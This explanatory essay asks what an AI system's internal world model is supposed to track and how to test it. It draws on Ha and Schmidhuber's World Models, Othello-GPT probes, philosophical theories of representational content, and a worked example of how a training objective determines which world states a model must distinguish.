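# What an AI system's internal model of the world is supposed to track, and how to test it

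## World models, targets and error

A world model is a set of states inside a trained AI system that represent states of something outside the system and that it uses to produce its outputs. The "world" can be as small as a game board, the streets of one city, another person's beliefs, or the current year. The idea is older than the field of AI. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism with a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head could try out alternatives before acting, as Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* recounts.

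Anyone who claims that an AI system has an internal model of the world also needs to say what the model should match. Otherwise, nobody can check whether the model is accurate.

### Looking inside a network

Most of these systems are neural networks, and many are language models. Developers train a language model by next-token prediction, which scores the network only on how well it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An algorithm then adjusts the network to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

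A network's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input. A probe is a small model, often a linear function, that researchers train to estimate a chosen quantity from the activations. They measure its accuracy against ground truth, the independently known value of that quantity. In an intervention, researchers change the activations to test whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts.

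*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) uses a 2017 experiment by Radford and colleagues to show how these parts relate. Radford's group trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found one neuron whose activation predicted a review's sentiment as well as the best methods of the day. They then fixed the neuron's value while the network generated text. Human labellers judged the text negative when the value was zero and positive when it was one. The neuron does not determine the next character, so it is at most a model of one aspect of the world that influences one aspect of the output. A later paper questioned how much the neuron matters for prediction, with results that Li and colleagues call unclear.

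### Explicit and implicit world models

A world model is explicit when engineers train a network to be one. *DreamTest* (2026), a paper on finding failures in trained agents, gives the usual description: the model learns how an environment changes in response to an agent's actions, and from a starting state it predicts the observations, the rewards and when the episode ends.

Modern work on world models begins with Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018), although *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the design back to a 1990 paper by Schmidhuber. The 2018 agent has three parts. A vision network compresses each video frame into a short list of numbers, $z_t$. A memory network with a running internal state $h_t$ takes the current compressed frame and the agent's action $a_t$, and outputs a probability distribution over the next compressed frame, $P(z_{t+1} \mid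 a_t, z_t, h_t)$. A controller picks actions using only $z_t$ and $h_t$. In a car-racing game, the controller had 867 parameters and the vision network had more than four million, so nearly all of the agent's learned parameters were in the world model. Giving the controller access to memory as well as vision raised its average score from 632 to 906, just over the 900 that counts as solving the game.

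Ha and Schmidhuber trained the parts one after another. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) still presents this staged approach as the most transparent version of the idea. The later Dreamer systems merge vision and memory into one jointly trained network.

An implicit world model is one that researchers find inside a network trained for something else. The best-known example is Othello-GPT, which was trained only to continue lists of Othello moves, but whose activations turned out to encode the state of the board. The designers of an explicit model know where it is, how the system learned it and which environment they built it to imitate, whereas researchers who find an implicit model have to work all of this out afterwards.

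Researchers disagree about what counts as a world model. Yunzhu Li, a computer scientist at Columbia University, requires "action-conditioned future prediction", as he told Live Science in *'World models' are the future of AI, but how do they work?*. He therefore excludes video generators such as OpenAI's Sora, which learned from video without any record of actions, although OpenAI had called Sora a "world simulator". For Kenneth Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, a network only has to represent the current state of the world, not simulate actions, but a simple function must be able to recover that representation from the network's activations. By their definition, Ha and Schmidhuber's network does not necessarily contain a world model.

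Part of the dispute is factual. The OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever holds that next-word prediction leads a network to a compressed, usable representation of the world, while the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati attributes the network's abilities to approximate retrieval from memorised text. Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes this disagreement and helps make it more definite with a scale from Jacob Andreas of MIT, which ranks models by the questions they can help answer. At the bottom is a look-up table of stored answers. Above it, a map of the solar system can also show which planet is closest to the Sun. Predicting where the planets will be tomorrow requires an orrery, a clockwork model of the solar system, and working out how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five percent heavier requires a simulator.

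### Content and target

Suppose a walker tries to find the station in town B using a street map of town A. She turns left where the map shows a square and ends up at a canal. She has made a mistake, even though the map shows every street in town A correctly.

In *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (1996), the philosopher Robert Cummins distinguishes a representation's content from its target. The content is what it actually represents, here the layout of A, and the target is what it is meant to represent on this occasion, here the layout of B. Error is a mismatch between the two, and it is possible only because what determines the content is independent of what determines the target.

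Cummins's own example is a chess program that looks ahead through a short series of moves. It needs to represent the board as it would stand after those moves, but it represents a different position, which happens to be a stalemate, and so rejects a move. To expose the error, we have to compare the representation with the position those moves would produce. Comparing it with the current board would not work, because a correct representation would not match the current board either.

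So a question like "how accurate is this map?" has no answer until a target is specified. The map is perfect when measured against A but useless when measured against B, and nothing about the paper and ink determines which to use. Cummins's chapter *More about Error* therefore treats accuracy as a relation between a representation and its target, one that comes in degrees, and distinguishes it from truth. He imagines a student who has to pick the best description of a finding about reading. The student picks a sentence saying that people recognise letters more easily inside words than alone. The sentence is true, but the effect also holds for pronounceable non-words, and another option covers both, so the student's answer is wrong.

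Accuracy also differs from usefulness. On a small atlas page, a map that leaves out half the streets may be more useful than a complete one that nobody can read.

Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent to play a game built on VizDoom, in which it must dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100. They first trained the memory network on 10,000 episodes of random play to predict the next frame and whether the agent dies. They then trained the controller entirely in the memory network's simulation of the game, and only afterwards put it into the real game. They repeated this at several settings of a "temperature", which controls how random the predictions are.

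| Temperature | Average score inside the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play in the real game averaged 210, so at the lowest temperature the controller had a nearly perfect score inside the model and did slightly worse than chance outside it. This happened because the modelled monsters never fire at that setting, whatever the agent does. The score of 2086 accurately measures how the controller performs in a game without fireballs, but it is more than ten times too high as an estimate of performance in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber built the memory network to stand in for the real game, so the real game is its target, and a monster that never fires is an error in the model.

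The best score in the real game came at 1.15, where the modelled fireballs can fly less predictably than real ones and the agent sometimes dies for no visible reason. Scores varied widely from run to run (1092 plus or minus 556), but training in a harder and noisier game than the real one clearly produced a better player. This is a good reason not to judge a model's accuracy by the success of the agent that uses it.

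The model also failed to track the number of monsters. In Cummins's terms, this error was forced if the scheme of representation could not have captured the number correctly, and unforced if it could have. The vision network produced a list of 64 numbers per frame for this game, which might be too short to record the count alongside everything else. Or the list might be long enough, but training did too little to make the network record the count. These two problems need different remedies, and the published scores are consistent with both.

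### Why a correlation cannot be wrong

Mitchell describes a network that learned to label photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. Its developers noticed that it was more likely to label a photograph malignant when it included a ruler. In the training photographs, rulers and malignant lesions tended to occur together.

An activation in this network might rise both with malignant lesions and with rulers. If it rises for a photograph of a harmless mole next to a ruler, it could be misrepresenting the mole as cancer or correctly representing the ruler. The correlations cannot settle which, because the activation correlates imperfectly with both. The shortfall from a perfect correlation counts as error only after someone has established which of the two the activation should track.

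Philosophers met this problem in theories on which a mental state represents whatever causes it. If a horse sets off the state that cows normally set off, then horses are among its causes, so the state represents "cow or horse" and no mistake has occurred. Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem. Cummins favours solving it by appeal to function, and he finds a similar solution in the work of Fred Dretske. A state that has the function of indicating one thing can be wrong, because it may indicate something else. In Cummins's example, Pavlov's dog hears a bell and forms a representation of food. The representation is correct if the mechanism that produced it has the function of representing what is about to happen, but it is an error if the mechanism's function is to represent the current sound.

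In an ordinary program, the programmer decides what a variable is supposed to track. A chess program may have a variable called CURRENT_POSITION, and the rest of the program uses its value as the position on the board. The design fixes this target, and the state of the actual game determines which value would be correct. A trained network's internal states have no such labels, so something else has to determine what they are supposed to track. This could perhaps be the training process or the way later layers use a state, and philosophical theories of content disagree about which facts count.

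Even a settled target may not be enough. Cummins holds that a representation represents everything that shares its structure, meaning everything whose parts and relations can be paired off with its own. Millikan (2021), in *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes*, objects that this pairing can be done in indefinitely many ways, so on a suitable reading the data structure in the chess program could represent any position. She holds that the right reading is the one that the representation's consumer, the part of the system that uses it, has the function of applying.

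This objection is a serious one for neural networks. A probe is a rule the researcher chose for reading activations, so extracting a board with one does not establish that the rest of the network uses those activations as a board. Evidence of that has to come from elsewhere, most obviously from interventions.

### The order of work

These points suggest a sequence for testing a claimed world model. Each step can fail in its own way.

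1. Choose a rule for what a state is about, and do so before seeing how well the state matches anything. People who skip this end up in disputes without a subject; Li and colleagues report heated conversations in which nobody could tell what the argument was over. It is also possible to cheat without meaning to, by picking as the target whatever the state happens to match best. By that method the map of A never fails, since one can always score it against A.

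2. Read the training objective, the quantity that training pushes up or down, and work out which differences in the world the network had to register to do well. The failure here is to credit a network with a target that training never singled out. The lesion photographs rewarded attention to rulers along with attention to lesions. Ha and Schmidhuber's controller found a related gap, steering into situations far from the random play in the training data, where nothing had corrected the memory network's predictions.

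3. Find the representation and show that the network uses it. A probe can succeed because the information was in the input all along. Simple counts of which words occur near which others already contain a rough linear model of geography, so a probe that reads the locations of cities from a language model has not yet shown that the network worked them out. A probe can also succeed on information that the later layers ignore.

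4. Exclude rival readings. With a flexible enough probe, a match proves next to nothing, because the same probe would have found a match in almost any activations. A simple probe can leave rivals standing too. Radford's neuron might follow what the reviewer felt, or only the tone of the words so far, and labels from people who read nothing but the text are poorly suited to tell these apart.

5. Score the representation against the ground truth for its own target. It is easy to score something nearby instead. Researchers at Harvard and MIT studied a language model that gave nearly perfect directions between points in Manhattan, as Quanta Magazine reports, and found that it had no coherent map of the streets. When they blocked one percent of the streets at random, its performance collapsed, where a consistent map would have let it find a way round. The near-perfect score was a fair score for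 directions on the usual streets. Li and colleagues give the limiting case, a program that predicts every next board in tic-tac-toe from a stored table of move sequences. It never makes a mistake, and they see no use in calling the table a model of the game.

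## Choosing a rule for what a representation is about

A language model given the words "Paris is in" will almost certainly continue with "France". Suppose researchers find a pattern of activations, P, that appears when the model processes text about Paris and raises the probability of "France". Before they can ask how accurate P is, they need to know what it should match.

P could be about at least three things. If it is about the city, it is correct as long as Paris is in France. If it is about text, it is correct as long as "France" is the word that usually comes next in this kind of writing. If it is about people's beliefs, it is correct as long as people think Paris is in France. P is currently correct in all three cases, so we can't tell which one it is about by measuring its accuracy.

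In unusual cases, P can be right about one candidate and wrong about another. If France secretly gave Paris to Belgium last night, P is wrong about the city but still right about text and beliefs. If fans of the film *Paris, Texas* flooded the internet with its title, P might become wrong about text but stay right about the city and beliefs. Widespread misconceptions have a similar effect in real life, because text and beliefs then match each other but not the world.

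Philosophers have developed four main kinds of rule for assigning content, and each can be adapted to choose between these candidates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) distinguishes what makes a state a representation from what gives it its particular content. This matters for P because evidence that P represents something may leave open whether it represents the city, the text or the beliefs.

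### What causes the state

The simplest rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the crude causal theory, is that a state represents a thing if and only if that thing causes every occurrence of the state. This theory faces Fodor's disjunction problem, which every other rule must avoid.

The problem arises for P in a language model. Paris, Texas, has its own Eiffel Tower. A local newspaper item about visitors to the tower might well activate P, and the model would then place the tower in France. Under the crude causal theory this is not an error, because stories about either Paris cause P, so P represents that the text is about one or the other.

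One fix is to count only what causes a representation under good conditions, which philosophers call a type 1 theory. For P, good conditions might mean a long, clear article that mentions the Seine. Only the French Paris triggers P in such articles. On this theory, P therefore represents the French Paris, and the Texan item triggers it by mistake.

It is hard to define "good" without assuming the answer. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes a horse that, in poor light, triggers the brain activation that dogs normally trigger, and asks why that state should represent a dog and not a "dog-under-ideal-conditions". Someone who thinks that P is about text can likewise define good conditions as passages typical of the training data, where P reliably correlates with "France" being the next word.

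Informational theories replace causes with probabilities. On Dretske's strict version, a state carries the information that something is so only if the probability of its being so, given the state, is one (assuming certain background conditions). Goldstein and Levinstein explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that other versions require only that the state raise the probability. Neither definition works well for a permanent fact. The probability that Paris is in France is practically one whatever the network is doing. An activation about bananas therefore carries this information on the strict definition, while no activation can carry it on the looser one. Informational rules suit facts that vary from one input to the next, such as which Paris an article is about or where the pieces stand on an Othello board.

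Even then they allow too many answers. The city's location influenced what people believed, their beliefs influenced what they wrote, and the network was trained on their writing. P may carry information about every link in this chain, and the rules do not determine which link P is about.

### What training selected the state for

According to teleosemantic theories, a representation's content depends on its function. On the usual account in biology, hearts have the function of pumping blood because past hearts, by pumping blood, helped their owners survive and reproduce. A heart that has stopped still has this function, so we can say it is failing. Dretske's answer to the disjunction problem applies the same idea to representation. If training kept P because it helped locate the French city, then P is wrong when it appears in response to the Texan newspaper.

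Training can arguably count as selection even though a network has no offspring. Several philosophers count learning as a source of functions, and Justin Garson argues that selection can occur without copying, as long as some things persist while others do not. Training fits this looser definition well enough, because it strengthens the internal states that reduce the network's errors and weakens others.

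Once a rule sets a standard of correctness, researchers can test whether a particular failure is a misrepresentation. Millière and Buckner (2026) give an example from grammar in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. Suppose a model is given a sentence with a singular subject and wrongly predicts a plural verb. Researchers check whether a probe of the model's activations classifies the subject as plural. If it does, they shift the activations towards "singular", changing as little other information as possible, and see whether the model now predicts a singular verb. If so, the model probably failed because an internal state had the wrong value. Researchers have to decide beforehand that the state is supposed to track grammatical number, because the experiment cannot establish this.

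The best-known objection to these theories is that they make content depend on history. Imagine two networks with identical weights (the numbers that training adjusts), one trained in the normal way and the other produced by luck from a random number generator. If functions come only from past selection, then P has content in the trained network and none in its twin, although no test on the networks could tell them apart. *The Concept of Representation in ML* presents this kind of case, a system with the right organisation but the wrong history, as a challenge to purely evolutionary theories. A conference abstract, *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), goes further and proposes to do without historical functions for AI.

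Working language models don't arise by chance, so the objection matters little in practice. But it does show that anyone who uses the teleosemantic rule needs to know how the network was trained. This can be hard to find out, because developers who release a model's weights often don't publish the training data or the instructions they gave to human raters.

### What the state's relations mirror

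Structural theories, such as Cummins's, hold that a set of internal states represents things whose relations match the relations among those states. P alone has no significant internal relations, so applying this rule means considering P together with the model's states for other places. Suppose the step from the model's pattern for Paris to its pattern for France has the same length and direction as the steps from Rome's to Italy's and from Lima's to Peru's. That step would then correspond to the relation between a capital and its country.

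Language models do contain regularities like this. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes a 2013 network in which taking the vector (the list of numbers) for "king", subtracting the one for "man" and adding the one for "woman" gave roughly the vector for "queen". He also describes how Abdou and colleagues gave three language models prompts containing colour words and compared the resulting activations with a standard three-dimensional colour chart. Similar colours tended to produce similar activations, and the match was modest but statistically significant. Other researchers have found comparable maps of places and dates.

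Structural rules allow for error without mentioning causes. If the model's pattern for Lima were in the position where Chile's capital should be, the map would be wrong about Lima, whatever had caused the pattern. But this assumes that the map's target is South America. Millikan's objection to Cummins applies here too, because the same vectors would match many other things under a different pairing.

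Most structural theorists therefore add that the system must exploit the correspondence. Williams quotes Lee and Calder's three-part summary: the system carries out a task, the result depends on a component that resembles the things relevant to the task, and success depends on how close the resemblance is. His main example is the rat's place cells, neurons that each respond to a particular location. Cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. According to several models of route-planning, a rat uses this network of connections to work out the shortest way to a goal, so it would take worse routes if the network matched the layout of its surroundings less closely.

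To show this for a language model, researchers would have to exclude two rival explanations that Williams identifies. The first is that the correspondence is a coincidence. The second is that the model's states match the structure of the text, which matches the structure of the world, but only the match with the text explains how the model performs. The second explanation could account for the colour result, because people may write about similar colours in similar ways.

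The worry comes from a thought experiment by Bender and Koller. Two English speakers stranded on separate islands exchange messages by underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually starts replying in place of one of the speakers. It can send a sensible-looking answer about coconuts but has no way to connect the signal "coconut" with coconuts. Williams points out that the structural rule does not escape this problem. If a model's only task is to produce text, it is hard to see how its success could consist in getting the world right.

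He still considers it possible that text-based models represent the world, and treats this as an empirical question. The answer would depend on how a model's performance varies with the match between its states and the world. For example, two towns may be close on the map but rarely appear in the same text. If a model's success at planning journeys between such towns depended on how well its states matched the roads, and the pattern of mentions could not explain this, that would be evidence that the states represent the roads.

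### What best explains the behaviour

Interpretationists start with a system's behaviour as a whole rather than its inner workings. They hold that a system believes Paris is in France if having that belief best explains what it does. For a language model, the evidence would include its answers about which currency a visitor to Paris needs, which country's parliament meets there, and whether the train from Lyon crosses a border.

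Interpretationism allows for error because the best explanation of a system's behaviour sometimes includes a false belief. If a model tells people that Sydney is the capital of Australia and also sends someone with business at the federal parliament to Sydney, a single mistaken belief explains both answers. One could avoid attributing a mistake by attributing a disjunctive belief instead, but that would explain the behaviour less well. A drawback is that interpretationism assigns the belief to the system and not to P, so researchers would still have to show that P is the state that produces the behaviour.

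Lederman and Mahowald (2024) arrive at this approach in *Bibliotechnism, the Novel Reference Problem, and the Attitudes of LLMs*. They first defend the idea that a language model is a cultural technology like a photocopier or a printing press. On that view, the sentence "Paris is in France" has its ordinary meaning when a model prints it, but the meaning comes from the people who wrote the training text, and the model needs no beliefs. They then point out that models sometimes introduce new names for new things, such as the parts of a picture they have just drawn with keyboard characters. Nobody in the training data used those names for those things, so the names can't inherit their meaning from the training text. If the model had beliefs and intentions, those would explain how the names refer.

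On this approach, the verdict depends on whether a model's behaviour is consistent. If a model places Paris in France or Belgium depending on how the question is worded, an interpreter has little basis for saying what it represents. Goldstein and Levinstein find suggestive evidence of stable plans in models that play games, but call the data inconclusive.

### Passing several tests at once

Goldstein and Levinstein are more confident that language models have representations of the world than that they have beliefs. They collect five conditions from the main theories of representation: internal states must carry information about the world, cause the system's behaviour, take part in recognisable patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and come from a process of selection. They argue that language models satisfy all five.

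The case study is Othello-GPT, a network trained on lists of Othello moves. In the original experiment, probes that classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank had an error rate of 1.7 percent. Othello has far too many possible games for the network to have memorised them all.

The list is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that language models have no representations, but it helps less in choosing a target. P could pass all five tests both as a representation of the city and as a representation of what people write about the city, because it carries information about both and their structures are similar. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open what in the world these models represent. If interventions on P failed to change the model's answers, that would be evidence against their view that P represents something, but successful interventions wouldn't settle what P represents.

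### Whether training on text can select for facts about the world

The most developed argument about targets is teleosemantic and comes from *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023). The paper begins with a puzzle from Stevan Harnad. Someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads only to more symbols, so the learner never finds out what any of them stand for. A language model computes with vectors instead of symbols, but it seems to have the same problem.

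Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for solving the vector grounding problem. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information. The final version of their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), still holds that language models can meet both conditions without cameras or bodies.

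On this account, language models meet the information condition as people often do. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still have thoughts about it because they learned of it from others, who had learned of it in turn. A language model adds one more link to such a chain. Williams doubts that this will be easy to work out in detail, since people constantly write about things that are absent, past, merely possible or fictional, and in those cases a word's appearance is a poor sign that the thing is there. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) adds that an appeal to history can make reference look too thin, as if it were just a link from a token through the training data to an object.

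The selection condition is harder. A model's immediate function is to predict the next token, which concerns text. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that, by predicting tokens, a model can also fulfil a further function that concerns the world. Their clearest case is preference tuning, a later stage of training in which people compare pairs of answers and an algorithm makes the preferred ones more likely. If the judges rank answers only by how true they are, internal states that carry information about Paris help the model produce the answers they prefer. Training keeps those states for that reason, so they have the function of tracking Paris. This holds even if the model is not very accurate, because a state can have a function and often fail at it.

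*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, accepts the teleosemantic framework for the sake of argument but disputes the result. It concludes that a pre-trained model's states represent co-occurrence statistics (which words appear with which), and that fine-tuning then redirects those states towards the beliefs people express in text and ratings. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, makes the similar complaint that a language model's selection history gets its connection to the world from human raters. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) stresses that people can easily distort whatever truths reach a model through its training data and ratings.

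The disagreement is clearest when a judge is wrong. Suppose a judge believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and prefers the answer that agrees. The algorithm responds only to the judge's preference. A state that tracked the judge's belief would therefore earn more reward here than one that tracked the truth, and the same reward whenever the judge was right. This seems to favour the judge's belief as what the state represents.

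But a pupil whose teacher marks her sums from a printed answer key is learning arithmetic, even if the key contains a few misprints. If she reproduces a misprint, she has made an arithmetic mistake. Her feedback comes through the key, but that does not automatically make it about the key. Coelho Mollo and Millière can say the same of human raters, whose judgements reward the truth mostly because the world has made those judgements true. The comparison does not settle the matter, since the pupil already understands what numbers are and the network starts without any such understanding. It does show that using human raters is not enough to make their beliefs what the network's representations are about.

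Deciding between these positions requires facts about how the reward was produced, because measuring the model's errors is not enough. If a model repeats its raters' misconception about Australia, one side can call this a misrepresentation of the world and the other an accurate representation of what people believe. If the raters judged only tone and politeness, Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument would give no reason to think that tuning made P about the city. The ICML paper's case for beliefs would not apply if the reward depended only on whether a program ran or crashed, since no human belief about the answer would affect the reward.

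In a later blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to robots that learn from images, language and movements together. Some of these robots' internal states persist because they help the robot produce a particular result in the physical world. Cojocariu's objection, that the connection to the world belongs to somebody else, is much weaker against such robots.

Tuning may affect only some states. Functions can change. A penguin's flippers are not for flying, although its ancestors' forelimbs were. Some theorists therefore give more weight to recent selection. But selection requires variation, and a pre-trained model probably gives the right country for Paris nearly every time. If no pair of answers differed on this point, preference tuning could not have selected for either answer, and P would presumably keep whatever target it had before. The same network could then contain some states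 about text and others about the world or about beliefs.

### How far pre-training alone can go

Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more cautiously, that predicting text can be enough in some domains. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations. People can say that Paris is in France in hundreds of languages and many phrasings, and a network that stored each version separately would need far more capacity than one with a single state that helped predict them all. Training should therefore favour states that track the hidden causes behind the text. *What Should Embeddings Embed?* gives this some mathematical support by showing that a model's embeddings (its internal vectors) correspond to summaries that keep what is useful for predicting the rest of the sequence. It also shows that in certain settings such a summary is a probability distribution over the hidden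 quantities that generated the data.

Othello-GPT is again the main example. When researchers changed its activations so that a square switched from "yours" to "mine", its predictions changed to fit the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the relevant states have the function of tracking the board. They are less confident that this holds for ordinary text, because games have fixed rules and a small set of possible positions.

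Most writing depends on the world only through a writer, whereas an Othello transcript depends directly on the board. To predict the next sentence of a blog by someone who thinks the Earth is flat, it helps more to track the writer's opinion than the shape of the Earth. So the argument from hidden causes supports the view that many states are about writers' beliefs at least as well as it supports the view that they are about the world. The argument also weakens the claim that pre-trained states represent only co-occurrence statistics, because the most efficient way to predict words may be to track something that is not a fact about words. In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, Dalla Riva (2026) uses small language models to study the separate question of which differences training can single out at all.

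The co-occurrence reading is most convincing for simpler systems. The abstract of *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, a talk at Umeå University, proposes starting with Word2Vec, a 2013 algorithm that learns a vector for each word by predicting which words appear near each other. Teleosemantics requires one mechanism that produces a state and another that uses it. Word2Vec's training uses the vector for "Paris" only to predict neighbouring words, so it is hard to find a function there that involves the city. Anyone who assigns P a target in the world should be able to say what a larger model's training adds.

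In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Fintan Mallory leaves both possibilities open, assuming only that networks come to represent their training data or more general features of it. He asks instead which parts of a network are the vehicles, the physical states that have the content. This question is not trivial for P, because a single neuron, a direction in the space of activations and a pattern spread over several layers could each have a different history of selection.

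### Sceptics about content in the system itself

Some critics think that none of the three candidates is P's target, because P has no content of its own. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues this using the same example. During training, a model learns that "Paris" appears with "France" and "capital", which is a pattern in how people talk. On this view, the model lacks experience of the world, and human users connect its output to the city. Whether P has content of its own therefore depends on what kind of contact the system has with its surroundings.

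The enriched uranium example counts somewhat against this requirement, although a critic can reply that people who have never seen uranium have seen other metals. Coelho Mollo and Millière also deny that adding a camera would be enough. A model that processes images still needs the right learning history for its states to represent more than patterns of pixels.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that an output has literal meaning only if its producer has certain intentions, which language models cannot plausibly have. A person answers a question as she does because she has beliefs about what the words mean and wants to answer sincerely, whereas a model turns one set of vectors into a probability distribution over tokens. Evidence of internal states that worked together as beliefs, desires and intentions do would weaken the argument.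 Its conclusion concerns outputs, however, so P could still have a target even if the sentence the model prints means nothing. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that a model with grounded states understands anything.

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) raises an objection about targets. Every representation leaves something out, and the paper argues that "nothing in the system determines which losses are correct". People decide that through the practice of giving and assessing reasons, so a richer world model would only give them a more elaborate object to interpret. On this view, more training of the same kind would not help, but the system might overcome the objection by taking part in the practice itself.

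One answer is that training penalises some omissions and not others, regardless of how anyone interprets the network. But people chose the training objective, so the sceptic can say that the standard still comes from people. This objection matters a great deal to the question of whether machines have minds, but much less to testing a world model. Millière and Buckner note that designers' intentions may supply the function in some artificial systems, and a network can still fail to meet a standard that a designer set.

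The teleosemantic rule is the best starting point for a test because it identifies a target without first checking what the state matches, and it allows the state to be wrong. It does not always select a single target from text, belief and world, so a careful tester would say which one the score refers to. All three candidates could also be wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the possibility that these systems, with their unusual histories, divide the world up in ways that fit no human concept.

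| Rule | Target it assigns to P | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Causal or informational | Whatever reliably produces P under good conditions, such as text about the French Paris | Probe results on a quantity that varies between inputs, and an independent reason for calling the conditions good |
| Teleosemantic, applied to pre-training | Patterns of words, or in limited domains the thing that generates the text | The training data and objective, and evidence that P improved predictions because it tracked this target |
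| Teleosemantic, applied to preference tuning | The city, according to Coelho Mollo and Millière; people's beliefs about it, according to *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* | What the raters rewarded, how they checked it, and whether tuning acted on P |
| Structural | The domain whose relations the model's states mirror and exploit, which could be geography or text | Evidence that success depends on how well the states match that domain and not merely a related one |
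| Interpretationist | The city, if a belief about the city best explains the model's behaviour | Consistent behaviour across many questions and tasks, and separate evidence that P contributes to it |

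## Working out what training rewards a model for tracking

Under the teleosemantic rule, an internal state is about whatever training selected it to track. To apply the rule, researchers need to know which differences in the world affected the training score. They can work out much of this on paper before looking inside the network. They take two possible states of the world and ask whether a model that treated them as the same would ever predict worse. If the two states require the same prediction on every training input, they are training-equivalent, and the score does not reward a model for telling them apart.

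### The cost of merging two states

Suppose a language model learns to predict the daily log of a small harbour. The log is about one ship, which is equally likely to be in any of four states:

- $w_1$: in the east dock
- $w_2$: in the west dock
- $w_3$: at sea with a cargo of tin
- $w_4$: at sea with a cargo of copper

In one context out of ten, the next word names the dock. It is "east" in $w_1$, "west" in $w_2$ and "none" in the other two states. In the remaining contexts, the next word depends only on whether the ship is in port, and the cargo never appears in the log.

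An encoding assigns a code to each world state, and the model predicts the next word from the code and the context. Suppose the encoding merges $w_1$ and $w_2$ by giving them the same code. When the next word in the log is the name of the dock, the model's best prediction is then 50 percent "east" and 50 percent "west". The loss on a word is $-\log_2$ of the probability the model gave it, so the loss is one bit on a word the model could have predicted with certainty. Contexts of this kind come up one time in ten, and the ship is in port half the time, so the merger raises the average loss by 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.05 bits per prediction.

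A model can merge $w_3$ and $w_4$ without doing worse on the objective, because the log is the same whatever the ship is carrying. If researchers found an activation that rose whenever the ship was at sea, they couldn't use the objective to argue that it was about $w_3$ rather than $w_4$.

Dalla Riva proves the general version. For an encoding $p$, the lowest average loss that any predictor can reach is

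$$L^*(p) = H(Y \mid C, W) + \mathbb{E}_{c}\Big[\sum_x \pi_x \, \mathrm{JS}_x(c)\Big].$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the next token $Y$ that remains given both the context $C$ and the exact world state $W$. No encoding can remove it. The second term is the additional uncertainty from merging states under the same code. For each code $x$, $\pi_x$ is the probability that the world is in one of the states with that code. The Jensen-Shannon divergence $\mathrm{JS}_x(c)$ measures how much the next-token distributions for those states differ in context $c$.

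The divergence appears because the best single prediction for a group of states is the average of their predictions, weighted by how likely each state is. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average penalty for using this single prediction instead of the one for the actual state. In the harbour example, it is one bit for the merged docks when the log records the dock, and zero otherwise. The excess can't be negative, and it is zero exactly when every code covers only training-equivalent states.

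Dalla Riva states that this result describes the optimum of the objective, not the solution a network reaches through gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of its weights. The result also sets only a minimum for what a model must distinguish. A model with a separate code for each of the four states would have zero excess too, so the loss permits a distinction between tin and copper without rewarding it. Dalla Riva defines a network's encoding by its outputs, so a network could distinguish tin from copper in its activations and still count as merging them if the difference never affected its predictions.

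Which states are equivalent depends on the data as well as the objective. A single customs form in the harbour's log could separate tin from copper, even if the objective remained next-token prediction. Dalla Riva tests this with very small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) trained on code in Lisp, a programming language that relies heavily on nested brackets. He varies the share of the training code that keeps its brackets, and none of the code is labelled as balanced or unbalanced. He then measures how much lower a network's loss is on valid code than on the same code with its brackets shuffled. With no brackets in training, the difference was −0.002, so the network was not sensitive to whether the brackets matched. The difference was 0.46 when a tenth of the code kept its brackets and 0.78 when all of it did.

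If a trained network gives the same output for two states under every possible prompt, prompting can't make it distinguish them. Further training might, because new kinds of training input can split a class of equivalent states. If the old inputs remain in the training data, adding new ones can't make the optimum merge states that the old inputs already separate.

### Which distinctions go first

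Real networks have limited capacity, and training may favour simple solutions. Dalla Riva models this by measuring an encoding's complexity as the entropy of its codes, which is roughly the number of bits needed to record which code applies. In the harbour example, four separate codes take 2 bits. Merging tin with copper reduces this to 1.5 bits without increasing the loss. This is the simplest encoding with zero excess, because any further merger would make predictions worse.

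He then charges a price $\beta$ for each bit of complexity. Keeping two groups of states apart is worthwhile only if

$$\mathbb{E}_c[\mathrm{JS}(c)] > \beta\, h(\lambda),$$

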